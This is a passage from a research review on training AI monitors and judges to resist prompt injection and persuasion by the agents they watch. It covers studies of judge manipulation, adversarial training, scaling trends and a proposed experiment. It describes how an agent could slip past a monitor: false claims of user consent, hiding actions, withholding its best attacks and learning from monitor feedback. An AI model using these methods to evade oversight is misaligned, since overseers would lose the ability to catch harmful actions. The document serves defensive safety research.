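| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58.9 | 57.8 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 60.3 | 18.1 | 11 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 60.8 | 17.2 | 17 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 69.5 | 25.9 | 93 |

More than half of GPT-5 nano's verdicts depended on who spoke first, even though it looks as independent as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the first column. The one-sided test is also closer to monitoring, because a transcript usually contains the agent's case with no reply.

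Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict much more often, in 55% of trials, when the one-sided argument came as a reply to its own earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis link this to sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user. The argument always opposed the earlier verdict, so the judge may have changed its verdict because of the argument or just because it was challenged. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) describes a control that could distinguish these two causes. The challenge sometimes supports the judge's original choice and sometimes opposes it, so a judge that reverses itself just because it was challenged will not move consistently towards the answer the challenger wants.

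GPT-5.1, by contrast, changed its verdict less often when it could see its earlier one. Developers should test how seeing earlier verdicts affects the model they use, especially in systems like FORK, whose guardrail sees its own past decisions while the agent keeps trying. Scoring each transcript without showing the model its earlier verdicts avoids the problem.

These cases were deliberately hard and had no agreed answer, whereas many of a monitor's cases do have one. The study also shows that people's opinions of an argument can be unreliable training labels. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100, compared with about 90 expected by chance. Labels for persuasion data should therefore be based on what happened in the transcript, not on people's impressions of the explanation.

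### How much empty rhetoric changes a score

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied persuasion that, unlike legal arguments, a judge should disregard entirely. The researchers had GPT-4o write flawed solutions to maths problems from six benchmarks, up to 100 from each, and people checked the results. Fourteen judge models then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without added persuasive language. The seven kinds of appeal, such as praise for the grader, did not change the maths.

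The added language led all 14 judges to give some wrong solutions higher scores. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 8%, comes from a single combination of judge, appeal and benchmark, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score rose from 3.88 to 4.19. Most effects were smaller. Across the four judges reported in most detail, the average increase was between 0.9% and 3.6%, depending on the appeal. These averages exclude every case in which the score did not rise. The added language lowered GPT-4o's scores in 28 of the 42 combinations of appeal and benchmark.

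Larger models were not reliably harder to persuade. Persuasion succeeded more often against the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 than against the 8-billion-parameter version. Combining two appeals had a larger effect than using one, raising one judge's scores by as much as 10.6%.

An 8% reduction in suspicion scores would mainly affect transcripts near the monitor's threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a score of 0.52 drops to 0.48 and the monitor lets the transcript through, but a score of 0.9 drops only to 0.83. Appeals like these are also easy to handle, because a monitor can safely ignore them, as it can injections. A false but relevant claim, such as that the user had approved the deletion, would probably change the score more.

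Hwang and colleagues tested two changes to the judge's prompt, using Qwen 2.5 14B on one of the benchmarks. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion and grade only the solution weakened some appeals but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make the bias worse, because the judge's own justification incorporated the persuasive language. The test was small, and there was little effect to remove, since no appeal had raised scores on that benchmark by more than 1.8% without either change.

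Google's warning to Gemini worked much better against injections, but it specifically prohibited disclosing private information. A judge told to disregard persuasion has to work out which sentences are persuasion. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the contrast suggests that prompts alone will be less effective against persuasion than against injections. Hwang and colleagues did not test whether training would work better.

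### Persuasion-balanced training

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models to keep a right answer when someone argues against it and give up a wrong one when someone corrects it, a method they call persuasion-balanced training. Their models are now old and answered trivia questions instead of judging transcripts, but the experiment measures what goes wrong when training teaches only resistance to persuasion.

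The training data came from conversations between two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both first answered a question separately, because a model that saw the other's answer usually adopted it, which left nothing to discuss. They then took turns as persuader and listener. At each turn, the researchers generated several replies by prompting the persuader to argue from logic, emotion or credibility, and the listener to be receptive or resistant. Each reply began a new branch, so one question produced a tree of conversations. A branch ended when the models agreed or after four turns.

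Every reply y in the tree then received a score:

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in c(y)} s(y')$$

Here correct(y) is 1 if reply y gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and c(y) is the set of replies that directly follow y. A reply therefore gets credit for right answers later in the conversation as well as for its own.

Suppose the question is when Rolls-Royce acquired Bentley. The right answer is 1931, but the persuader insists on 1998. If the listener says only that it disagrees, that reply earns nothing itself, but it scores 3 if three right answers follow. If the listener accepts 1998, the models agree, the branch ends and the reply scores 0. The two replies become a preference pair, with the disagreement marked as better. In another branch, the listener may start with a wrong answer, and the reply that concedes then scores higher.

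The researchers kept a pair only if a separate model confirmed the two replies gave different answers. Examples of resisting outnumbered examples of accepting, so they discarded some of the resisting examples to balance the set. They then trained in two stages, first with SFT on the better reply in each pair, then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one without a separate reward model.

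For comparison, they also trained models on only the resisting or only the accepting examples. They tested all of them on new trivia dialogues, half of which called for resistance and half for acceptance. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent of dialogues answered correctly:

| Training | Should keep a right answer | Should accept a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
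| Accept only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Resist only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Training the model only to resist persuasion almost destroyed its ability to accept corrections. In that training set, the better reply always resists the other speaker, so the model can do well by disagreeing every time, regardless of who is right. It also learned to invent reasons for rejecting corrections. One example asked who besides Geoff Hurst scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final. When the other speaker correctly named Martin Peters, the resist-only model claimed that his goal had been an own goal.

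Resist-only training did not help the 70B model keep right answers, probably because in some runs the model learned to refuse to answer. The smaller models did learn to resist. Mistral 7B kept its right answers 64.7% of the time, up from 25.3%, but accepted corrections only 22.4% of the time, down from 65.6%.

When an adversary argued for false answers over several rounds, the untrained 70B model adopted them 60.8% of the time, the balanced model 22.7% and the resist-only model 15.1%. A test of resistance alone would have favoured the resist-only model, although the balanced model was the better choice. Tests of monitors therefore need to include harmless transcripts in which the agent's explanation is true and the monitor needs it to judge the transcript correctly. Otherwise, a monitor that distrusts every explanation will score well.

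### What a trained judge should rely on

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how the balanced version of Llama 3.1 8B decided whether to change its answer. A simple statistical model predicted its choice 96% of the time. The only significant predictors were the probabilities that Llama gave to its original answer and to the proposed one. How confident the speakers sounded made no significant difference. Llama had apparently learned to choose the answer to which it gave the higher probability.

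Judging claims by their plausibility works for trivia because the model's training data covers World Cup finals, but it doesn't cover what a particular user agreed to yesterday. A monitor therefore has to look for the consent itself. If it relied on plausibility, it would accept false claims of consent to actions that users often approve, and a capable agent would choose such claims.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) later refined the training data by building two DPO datasets from three-turn dialogues with Llama 3.1 8B. The first rewards resisting misinformation, and the second adds examples of accepting valid corrections. Each turn supplies two preference pairs, one for the model's reply and one for the position it takes afterwards. The position pairs matter more for a monitor that only outputs a score.

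*Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) argues that training needs three kinds of example. A model should resist bare pressure, update on a reliable source and reject an unreliable one, even when all three assert the same thing. Training on only the first two contrasts bare assertions with claims that come with reasons, but doesn't vary the reliability of the source, so a model could learn to accept any claim that comes with reasons. That would make a monitor easy to deceive, because an agent that wants to hide something can always write reasons.

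Preference training on examples labelled by reliability taught models to make the distinction, but supervised imitation of the same target answers did not. Preference training also worked when the researchers never paired accepting and rejecting on the same question, so covering all three cases seems to matter more than matching them exactly. If this holds for monitors, SFT on the correct score may be a poor way to teach resistance to persuasion, although it did well on transcripts without attacks. It may not hold, because the experiment concerned what models report after hearing a source, which is a different kind of target from a single verdict token.

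The three cases translate naturally into transcripts. In the following invented examples, the agent deletes a backup and writes each time that the user had agreed:

| Evidence in the transcript | Correct label |
|---|---|
| Nothing except the agent's statement | Bad |
| A message from the user that approves this deletion | Harmless |
| A note recording the user's approval, in a file that the agent wrote | Bad |

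The agent says the same thing in each example, so the monitor can't get the labels right by reacting to the sentence's wording. It also can't rely on finding a second mention of approval, because the third example has one. Trainers can label the examples reliably because they choose the evidence. The examples would need to vary in subject and in where the evidence appears, or the monitor might learn to check only for a user message that mentions backups.

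Human preferences would be a worse source of labels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared six fine-tuned judges with the models they came from. Most became more consistent, but the JudgeLRM models became less so, which the paper attributes to biases in their training data. The test measured consistency rather than resistance to persuasion, but the risk is similar because a monitor trained on the verdicts of people who accepted convincing excuses will learn to accept them too.

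### Checking claims with a different model

An operator can also protect a monitor without training it. *Persuasion Attacks Can Decrease Effectiveness of CoT Monitoring* tested one such defense on actual monitors by giving them access to the agent's reasoning. In 40 tasks, agents followed instructions to argue for actions that violated the monitor's policy, and the monitor decided whether to approve them. Access to the agent's reasoning raised the monitor's approval of harmful actions by 9.5% on average.

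The researchers then added a second model to check the facts. When the fact-checker came from a different model family than the monitor (for example, GPT-4.1 checking facts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet), approval of violations fell by up to 45%. When the same model filled both roles, it fell by only 6%. An operator who pairs two arbitrary models should expect a reduction smaller than 45%.

A likely reason for the difference is that an argument that persuades a model as a monitor also persuades it as a fact-checker. Apollo Research found this kind of overlap in ordinary scoring errors, and the fact-checking result suggests that the overlap extends to persuasion.

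Fact-checking suits the two-sided standard because the judge still sees the agent's explanations, so a true claim can clear an innocent agent. It works best on claims that the record can settle, such as whether a file was a duplicate or whether the user mentioned the backup. It is much less useful for claims about what the agent meant to do. It also adds a model call for every transcript it checks, and the fact-checker reads the same persuasive text, so an agent could try to persuade both models.

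An agent's explanations can also make its misbehaviour easier to catch. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that monitors reading models' reasoning missed little misbehaviour, and missed less when explanations were longer. But they also raised many false alarms. The paper's measure of over-sensitivity reached 54.7% for Qwen3-14B, because monitors reacted to individual phrases instead of the model's overall behaviour. The fact-checking study may have found the opposite effect of explanations because its agents were told to argue their case. Reasoning is probably useful evidence when the agent writes it for its own use, but becomes risky when the agent writes it to convince the monitor.

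### Withholding the agent's account

Anthropic chose to hide the agent's arguments from the classifier in auto mode, which sees the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages and the descriptions it attaches to its commands so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also withholds tool results, because outsiders' injections enter through them.

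Anthropic also tested letting the classifier read the agent's messages and the tool results as well, but it then did worse on real cases of agents exceeding their instructions. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less room to slant its account of events. When the classifier saw only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because without the users' messages it could not tell which actions were authorised.

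This protection deprives the classifier of useful evidence. If an agent cancels a job whose name the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name by searching or made it up. It also can't detect a harmful intention that appears only in the agent's reasoning while the command looks innocent. And because the agent can't explain its actions to the classifier, some harmless ones will look unauthorised.

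Even when text is withheld, an agent can still try to persuade the classifier through comments in the code it runs, as with the action-only monitors trained on synthetic misbehaviour. Delegation creates another opportunity. When one agent assigns work to a second, the first agent's instructions replace the user's message in the second agent's transcript, so everything the second agent does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier at the moment of delegation, when it can still compare the assignment with what the user asked for.

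Withholding text also doesn't stop the classifier from reading too much into the user's own words, which caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic already instructs the classifier in its prompt to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It tried further changes to the prompt and found none whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Training on examples like those in the table above might work better, because they require the monitor to check exactly what the user approved.

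Some of the lost evidence can come from sources other than the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier explicit rules for handling data and more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public or contains unsaved work. With this information, the classifier did not need the agent to explain that a repository was private. Across the attacks Apollo had shared and those it had held back, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

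The classifier could also refer doubtful claims of consent to the user, who knows whether they are true. But people who have to approve many actions stop reading carefully. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product, so the gap may be smaller in practice. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval. Part of that difference exists because most single actions are safe, but the difference also suggests that users think more carefully about a few substantial questions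 than about many small ones.

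## Robustness to unseen attacks and to stronger attackers

Apollo held back some of its attacks during the auto-mode trial, so the final miss rate covered attacks that Anthropic could not have designed for. Deployment is a harder test because a monitor may read text from models that did not exist when it was trained.

An attack can be new to a monitor in four ways. The wording may be new, as when a monitor trained on notes with instructions to give the lowest score sees those instructions rephrased. The attack family may be new, as when a monitor trained only on notes is tested on fabricated system messages. The attacker model may be new. Finally, the attacker may be more capable than any used in training. New wording is the easiest to test but reveals the least about future attackers.

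### A scaling study of attack and defence

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness changes when the attacker searches for longer, the defender trains for longer or the model under attack gets bigger. They studied text classifiers, which read a text and give a verdict as monitors do, but classifiers handle short texts and simple questions.

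The researchers fine-tuned models on six binary classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, and which of two AI replies is less harmful. They mainly used ten models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and repeated some experiments with Qwen2.5.

The attacker adds a few tokens to the text, usually at the end, and succeeds if a correct verdict becomes a wrong one. The simplest attack tries random tokens until it succeeds. A stronger one, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses the classifier's gradients to choose which token to replace next, so it needs access to the weights. A third, BEAST, builds a string token by token, keeps the most promising candidates, and doesn't use gradients.

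Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against attacks. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, the researchers ran GCG against the current classifier and added 200 attacked texts to a pool. They trained the classifier on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from ordinary data, favouring recent attacks and those with a high loss. They lengthened the GCG search from 8 steps to 64 over the rounds, because an attack of fixed strength would soon stop finding errors. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size. Accuracy on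 ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

*Effects of Scale* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, compares the compute used by adversarial training and by increasing model size. Adversarial training cut attack success from 95% to 2% with less than 2% of the compute spent on pretraining. Increasing size alone took much more compute and, in the best case, cut attack success from 99% to 15%.

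These success rates are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and small. The relation between the attacker's and defender's resources is more useful for thinking about monitors.

### When both sides double their compute

Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate on a single text against the compute the defender has spent on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, a straight line in such a plot means

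$$A = kD^{m}$$

where D is the defender's compute, A is the attacker's, k is a constant and m is the slope. With a slope of 1, doubling D doubles A, and neither side gains if both double their spending. On the spam task, the slope was below 1 for every model size, which favours the attacker.

The paper plots these slopes but doesn't give their values, so this example uses a hypothetical slope of 0.7. If the defender doubles its compute, the attacker needs 2<sup>0.7</sup>, or about 1.62, times as much as before to succeed 2% of the time. An attacker that has also doubled its compute has 1.23 times what it needs, so it succeeds slightly more often than that. After ten doublings on each side, both use 1,024 times as much compute, but the attack needs only 128 times as much, so the attacker has eight times what it needs for a 2% success rate.

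What the attacker gains from this surplus depends on how fast success grows with compute. Howe and colleagues describe that relation with

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

where ρ is the success rate, κ is the attack compute, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. While ρ is small and a is 1, doubling the compute roughly doubles the success rate. With that value of a, eight times the necessary compute would raise success from 2% to 14%.

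A smaller *a* means that extra compute helps the attacker less. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* gives regressions in its figures for how *a* changed with model size before adversarial training. For GCG, each tenfold increase in parameters lowered *a* by 0.42 on film reviews and by 0.33 on judging which reply is more helpful. On the other four tasks, the fitted change ranged from −0.24 to +0.07, but size explained less than a fifth of the variation. A larger model therefore slows the attacker's progress on some tasks and has little clear effect on others.

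Earlier accounts of the project were slightly more favourable to the defender. At a target success rate of 5%, *Effects of Scale* found an advantage for the attacker on film reviews but rough parity on spam for the smaller models. In a talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024), one of the paper's authors, said that doubling the compute used for adversarial training doubles the compute an attacker needs, but that defence still needed orders of magnitude more compute than attack. The later paper reports that the compute an attacker needs less than doubles. The slope evidently depends on the task, the target and the version of the experiment, so forecasting from any single value would be unwise.

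Larger monitors may benefit more from adversarial training. It increased the effort needed for an attack more for large models than for small ones, and Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this continues. Operators who choose small monitors to save money would miss this larger gain.

The defender pays once for training that protects the monitor on every transcript, whereas the attacker's spending produces a single text. *Effects of Scale* points out that making an attack 100 times as expensive matters much less if it originally cost $0.01 than if it cost $10,000.

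A monitored model can't normally run GCG because it has no access to the monitor's weights. It would have to use its compute to reason about what to write, and these experiments don't show that such reasoning follows the same curve. But Wallace and colleagues' untrained attacker gained more from revising its drafts as the number of queries grew, which suggests a similar pattern when the attacker gets feedback.

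### Attacks in a new place

Howe and colleagues also tested adversarially trained classifiers on attacks that differed from the training attacks:

| Training attack | Test attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | Protection carried over at every size |
| GCG at the end of the text | BEAST at the end | Protection carried over at every size |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG inserted 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their protection; small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
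| GCG at the end of the text | GCG at the start | No size was reliably protected |

BEAST is a weaker attack than GCG, so the second result is less impressive than it looks. The last result is the most worrying, because the classifiers seem to have learned to disregard meaningless tokens mainly at the end of the text rather than wherever they appear, although the larger ones generalised further. The researchers ran the attack at the start of the text only once per model because it took a lot of compute.

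Training on random tokens gave less protection against GCG, and the project's accounts differ on which models benefited. In July 2024, FAR.AI's post *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* reported that only the larger models benefited, and suggested that they had learned an abstract idea of defence. The later paper found that GCG's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models, and that large models gained little. Neither result is a safe basis for predicting how a large monitor would generalise from weak attacks.

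The monitor that Martin and Roger trained did cope with injections in a new position. Those injections were sentences, and a language model may generalize more easily from sentences than from strings of odd tokens. Even so, varying the position of training attacks would take little extra work, and the classifier results show that training without that variation can leave a model vulnerable to attacks in new positions.

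### What the experiments have covered

The next table sorts the main experiments by what was new in their tests. "Not separated" means that the tests may have included new attack families, but the researchers did not measure them separately.

| Experiment | System | New wording | New attack family | New attacker | More capable attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and Roger | Monitor | Yes | No | No | No |
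| Shi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 | Agent | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wallace and colleagues, GPT-5.6 | Agent | Yes | Not separated | Yes, people | Not measured |
| Man and colleagues, FORK | Guardrail | Yes | Not separated | Yes | Not measured |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Verifier | Yes | Not separated | Yes, newly trained from the same model | No |
| Tamber and colleagues | Text scorers | Yes | Yes | Different search methods | Not measured |
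| Howe and colleagues | Classifiers | Yes | Different search methods and positions | Not applicable | More compute only |

The only experiment on a monitor tested only new wording, a new domain and a new position. No experiment in the table tested increasingly capable attackers against a defender whose training had stopped at a known level.

Several studies pitted a strong attacker against a weak judge. In the prover-verifier games, for example, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute became harder to fool. This suggests that a weak judge can learn to resist a much stronger attacker that helped produce its training data. It does not show whether the judge would resist an even stronger attacker whose attacks it has never seen.

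### Reasons to expect robustness to carry over

One argument for optimism is that a monitor has no reason to obey any instruction in the text it judges, so one rule covers every family of injection. A more capable attacker can write more convincing instructions, but a monitor that has learned the rule will ignore those too. Martin and Roger's transfer result and GPT-5.6's resistance to many held-out attacks fit this view.

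Other results show that training often teaches a narrower rule. Howe and colleagues' classifiers failed when the attacker moved ten meaningless tokens to the start of the text. Huang and colleagues' verifier became more vulnerable to injections after fine-tuning on ordinary answers. A skilled attacker may also disguise an instruction as part of the monitor's own prompt. Most importantly, the rule doesn't cover persuasion, because the monitor needs some of the agent's explanations and so can't ignore them all.

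A second reason for optimism is that developers can train a monitor against thousands of attacks, while a deployed agent may get only a few chances before somebody shuts it down. Extra rounds kept improving robustness in the classifier experiments, but in FORK the improvement stopped after two updates, and Tava's attackers grew less varied as training continued. More practice helps only while the attacker still finds errors that the monitor has not learned to avoid. Howe and colleagues could keep finding such errors by lengthening the search. If the attacker is a language model, developers would need a better model, more help for the existing one, or a reward for new strategies.

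Developers could also train the monitor against each new model before deploying that model, so that the attacker in training is as capable as the model the monitor will watch. This relies on the new model attacking as well as it can. A model that intended to deceive the monitor later would have a reason to withhold its best attacks, and developers might not notice. Using RL to train the model to attack would push it to use them, but would also teach it to deceive monitors, so developers should not deploy the trained copy.

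Apollo Research's hope that repeated rounds favour the monitor also assumes that deployed models get no matching chance to adapt, which its agenda does not test. The assumption is most plausible for a monitor that reports only to people and whose scores never affect any model's training. Elsewhere, there are several ways for information to reach an attacker:

- A monitor that blocks actions, as auto mode does, gives the agent feedback within a session.
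- Developers may remove flagged transcripts before they use the rest to train the next model. Any misbehaviour that remains is misbehaviour the monitor missed, so the next model could learn from it without ever receiving the monitor's score as a reward.
- Outsiders can plant different injections in many places and see which ones work. They can adapt even if each agent they target starts afresh.
- Later models may learn about a monitoring method from published papers and code.

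The second route is possible given how developers reuse data, but it is not a documented case. Each of these routes gives an attacker far less information than training with the monitor's score as the reward. But a capable attacker may not need much, since Terekhov and colleagues found that frontier models could already write effective injections against monitors without help.

### Reasons to expect a stronger attacker to succeed

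A more capable model may think of attack families that no training attacker could have produced. Juneja and colleagues saw a small version of this problem when their generator rarely misused a theorem's conditions and the reward model kept accepting such errors. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Back to Basics* that tests of monitors probably understate what future agents will attempt, because researchers can elicit only the attacks that current agents can carry out.

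With human help, an attacker model can produce some attacks it would not have thought of itself. MonitoringBench, a collection of attacks for testing monitors, combines ideas from human researchers with ideas from agents that explored the environment. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the attacks, and the transcripts were then refined against three monitors to look less suspicious. Training on attacks like these would expose a monitor to more than Opus would produce alone, but the training would still not cover approaches that neither the people nor the models had thought of.

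A stronger attacker may also know how the monitor works. Ben-Levi and colleagues published their code and prompts, and acknowledge that future scheming agents could use them to evade the method. They concluded that the benefit to other researchers far outweighed this risk because their tools are so preliminary. Knowing the general method is less useful to an attacker than knowing where a particular monitor fails. An operator can therefore publish how it trains its monitor and keep the criteria, threshold and training attacks private, although this makes it harder for outside researchers to check the operator's claims.

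The hardest problem is an argument the monitor can't check. If an agent changes an encryption routine and claims that the new version is equally safe, a small monitor may lack the knowledge to tell whether it is. Adversarial training on excuses would not supply that knowledge. The monitor could treat every claim it can't verify as suspicious, but a capable agent's honest work will also contain many such claims, so false alarms would rise as agents improved.

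Monitors already fail in this way. Ben-Levi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 agents classify 1,200 missed attacks, 200 from each of six monitors:

| What went wrong | Missed attacks |
|---|---|
| The monitor did not notice the malicious action | 621 |
| It noticed only part of an attack spread over several steps | 34 |
| It described the harmful behaviour but accepted a false innocent explanation | 273 |
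| It identified the attack but gave too low a score | 272 |

About half of the misses occur because the monitor fails to notice the attack, and almost a quarter because it accepts a false explanation. A stronger attacker could try to increase either share by hiding its actions better or explaining them more convincingly.

### Narrowing the gap with program analysis

Ordinary software can do some of the checking that is difficult for a weak monitor. Ben-Levi and colleagues gave monitors hints produced by three kinds of program analysis and tested them on 1,037 MonitoringBench attacks. They did not fine-tune the monitors, so the method is an alternative or addition to adversarial training.

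One tool traces how files and commands depend on each other. It can link steps that look harmless on their own, such as writing a script, making it executable much later and running it later still. Another is a set of ordinary security scanners that look for exposed passwords and suspicious patterns such as changes to a firewall. A third uses fixed rules to compare the agent's actions with a "contract", a list of what the task permits and forbids. A language model writes the contract from the user's task alone.

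These tools suit a monitor that faces persuasion, because an agent can't change the contract by arguing. If a user asks for a software update and the agent opens a new network port, the hint lists the port as unauthorised, whatever the agent writes about it. The monitor still has to decide how serious this is.

The researchers built the hints into a two-stage monitor. An extractor reads the full transcript and selects the suspicious steps. An evaluator then reads only those steps and gives the score. Adding hints raised AUC for all six monitors. The weakest, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4.1-mini, gained up to 0.21, and more capable ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 gained up to 0.07. Recall at a 5% false positive rate rose for five of the six, by as much as 19 percentage points.

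The highest recall highlighted in the paper was 51.8%, for Qwen3.6-Flash. At the company with 100,000 transcripts and 20 bad ones, a monitor with this recall and a 5% false positive rate would catch about 10 of the bad transcripts and raise about 5,000 false alarms. Ben-Levi and colleagues therefore suggest using such monitors as an early layer that passes cases on to something stronger.

Hints corrected 305 of the 1,200 misses, about a quarter, at similar rates for every type of failure. Far fewer of the remaining misses were failures to notice the action. The monitor now usually saw the attack but accepted the agent's explanation or scored the attack too low, so program analysis leaves much of the persuasion problem unsolved. Ben-Levi and colleagues recommend training monitors specifically to score correctly when they have all the evidence, which is similar to the training on true and false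 claims of consent described earlier.

Two smaller experiments, on 200 attacks and 200 harmless transcripts, are relevant to cases where the attacker is stronger than the monitor. Replacing only the extractor in the GPT-4.1-mini monitor with Qwen3.6-Flash raised AUC from 0.68 to 0.71. Replacing only the evaluator raised it to 0.79, close to the 0.81 that Qwen reached in both roles. An operator who can afford only one strong model should therefore use it as the evaluator, which judges the evidence and also has much less text to read.

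The other experiment gave the monitor a description of how the agent might be trying to deceive it. With sceptical wording, GPT-5.4-mini's recall rose from 43% to 60%, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 18% to 14%. Neutral wording raised GPT-4.1-mini's recall to 31%. A warning that helps a capable monitor may therefore reduce a weak monitor's recall at the false positive rate an operator needs.

The researchers developed the hints and prompts on other transcripts from the same benchmarks, so the results may be better than they would be elsewhere. The benchmark's creators had refined the attacks against monitors, but not against these hints. An agent that knew the scanners' patterns could try to write commands that avoid them. The gains therefore measure how much the hints help against strong hidden attacks, not how well they work against an attacker that adapts to them.

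### An experiment that varies the attacker's ability

A direct test would train a monitor against attackers up to a certain level of ability and then test it against stronger ones. Researchers could run this test with existing models, using older or smaller models to write the training attacks and the best current models to stand in for future attackers.

The researchers would first rank the attackers by how far each one lowers the scores of a separate monitor that plays no other part in the experiment, giving every attacker the same budget. Release dates and general benchmarks are poor guides, because a model can be good at mathematics but mediocre at misleading a monitor.

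Suppose this gives five levels. One monitor would train on attacks from levels 1 and 2, and another on attacks from levels 1 to 3, with the same number of attacks for each. Otherwise, a monitor might do better just because it had more data. Every attacker would then attack both finished monitors. The gap g is the attacker's level minus the highest level in the monitor's training, so level 5 is three levels above the first monitor's training and two above the second's. The main result would be recall as a function of the gap:

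$$R(g) = \Pr\big[\,s(a_g(\tau)) \ge t \;\big|\; \tau \text{ is bad}\,\big]$$

τ is a transcript, a<sub>g</sub>(τ) is the same transcript after an attacker at gap g has added its text, s is the monitor's score and t is the threshold. The researchers would set t in advance so that 0.5% of harmless transcripts get scores of t or higher. With 10,000 harmless transcripts, that would be 50, which is enough for a usable estimate. The harmless set should include transcripts with ignored injections and transcripts with true explanations.

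All attackers should work on the same transcripts of misbehavior and change only the agent's words. If each attacker carried out its own sabotage, stronger attackers would also hide their actions better, and the graph would combine the effects of manipulation and concealment. A separate run with live agents could measure both together.

The comparison also needs an untrained monitor with a good warning in its prompt. The invented figures below, in percent recall, show why:

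| Monitor | Gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with a warning | 60 | 52 | 45 | 40 |
| Trained, if robustness carries over | 85 | 78 | 71 | 66 |
| Trained, if it does not | 85 | 62 | 47 | 40 |

Recall falls in every row because stronger attackers are harder to resist, so the effect of training is measured by the gap in recall from the first row. If the gap stays near 25 points, the protection extends to attackers not seen in training, but if it shrinks to zero, training has protected the monitor only against attackers similar to those it was trained on.

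The researchers should graph injections and persuasion separately, because the curve for injections should be flatter if the argument about one general rule is right. Testing a held-out attack family at every level of attacker strength would show whether the losses come from new kinds of attack or from more skilled attackers. The researchers could also give each attacker no feedback, a few verdicts or unlimited trial runs. If recall stayed high without feedback and collapsed with it, Apollo's hope would depend on keeping the monitor's verdicts away from the models it watches.

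The graph can extend only as far as the strongest attacker available today. Whenever a stronger attacker model appears, researchers could repeat the test on the original monitors without retraining them. Each repeat would add a point to the graph and show whether the earlier curve had predicted it.
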